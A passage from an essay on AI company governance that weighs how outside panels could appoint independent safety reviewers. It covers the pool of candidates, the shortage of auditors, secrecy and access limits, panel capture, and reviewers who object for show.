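Under these assumptions, protecting the existing staff works better than widening the pool if more than about 12% of accepters would dissent at the start. Otherwise, widening the pool works better. The public record can't show whether the real companies are above or below 12%. The protest resignations of 2024 suggest that the figure at OpenAI was well above zero, but most of the staff never faced a choice that outsiders could see.

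The wider pool could reduce dissent. Accepters might be more willing to dissent than objectors, because disappointed believers care more about a broken promise. If 40% of accepters and only 20% of objectors were willing, the wider pool would lower the overall share of willing dissenters from 39% to 37%. Protection wouldn't have this drawback unless it also attracted people who wanted job security and preferred to avoid conflict.

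### Too few qualified outsiders

Schuett concedes that hardly anyone knows both AI and auditing, and suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI experts in auditing. The shortage is worst for people who test the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary computer-security auditors could do much of the checking of who has access to a model and whether the company's monitoring detects misuse. Checking whether managers followed the release rules requires even less knowledge of AI. A bank auditor with 20 years' experience could find out whether Halden's chief scientist had overruled a tester and left this out of the report to the board.

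The outside body could also nominate people from within the industry, such as a tester from a rival company or someone already on the staff. This would ease the shortage of candidates, but these people have been through the same selection, so few of them would be objectors.

Demanding jobs are also hard to fill. Schuett and colleagues expect that few qualified people would work full-time on an ethics board, because most already have good jobs. A full-time safety post can at least offer a competitive salary, but a panel member who spends two days a month reading applications will usually do it for the public good. Halden could pay the panel's fees into a fund run by somebody else, so that members wouldn't depend on Halden's goodwill.

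### Secrets, trust and access

AI companies have real secrets to protect, including model weights and test results that could help someone build a weapon. Gomez and colleagues accept that deeper access makes an audit better but also makes a leak more likely. They discuss giving reviewers different levels of access, limiting how much they can see at once, and letting them read the most sensitive material only in a controlled room.

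Secrecy is a stronger argument against bringing in outside reviewers than against letting outsiders appoint the company's own. A judge chosen by a commission still works for the courts, and a head of testing chosen by a panel could be Halden's employee, with the same background checks and duty of confidentiality as other employees. The panel would need to see résumés and references, and perhaps a sample of each candidate's work, but not the model.

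Colleagues' trust would be harder to replace. Staff may avoid a reviewer who they suspect wants a reason to stop their project. Schuett expects some suspicion of any new audit team and thinks trust would grow with time, but that might be too slow for a company that releases several models a year. Internal auditors have a partial remedy, since their standards treat restricted access as a threat to independence, which they must report to the board. A safety reviewer with the same right could tell the directors which log had not been provided, but might still rely on engineers to learn that the log existed.

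A newcomer could therefore work alongside an experienced accepter, who would know where to look and whom to ask. The second salary would be a tiny part of what the company spends on a model, even if the company objected to paying two people to do one job.

### Captured panels and objections for show

The company may win over the panel, just as it might have won over the reviewer. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors who are independent on paper. Panel members could also hope for research grants, invitations or a job from the company. AI safety is a small field, so several of them would probably have trained with the candidates or worked for the company. A panel that picks its own successors is harder for the company to control, but it may become insular.

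The panel, captured or not, would have to explain its choice if it published its reasons along with the number of applicants and their backgrounds, with names removed. Members could serve a single fixed term and agree not to work for the company for some years afterwards. At least a few should come from fields such as aviation or medicine, so that they have no career in AI to protect. A captured panel would still do some good if the company had to persuade seven people instead of none, but it could also do harm by making a compliant reviewer look independent.

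The opposite danger is that a reviewer objects for show. A campaign group may give its nominee more credit for a dramatic refusal than for quietly improving a safeguard. If several refusals turn out to be baseless, executives will stop listening to later ones. Other safety teams may also become careless if they assume that the official critic will catch everything, a problem Schuett and colleagues foresee for ethics boards.

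Long fixed terms would make a nominee less dependent on the group that nominated them. The company could also require every objection to state its evidence and what would settle it, such as repeating a test with a threshold agreed in advance. After two or three years, the directors could compare the objections with what happened. This would be a fair way to judge a reviewer who had objected to a released model, but a reviewer who had stopped a release would be much harder to judge, because nobody would know what the model would have done.
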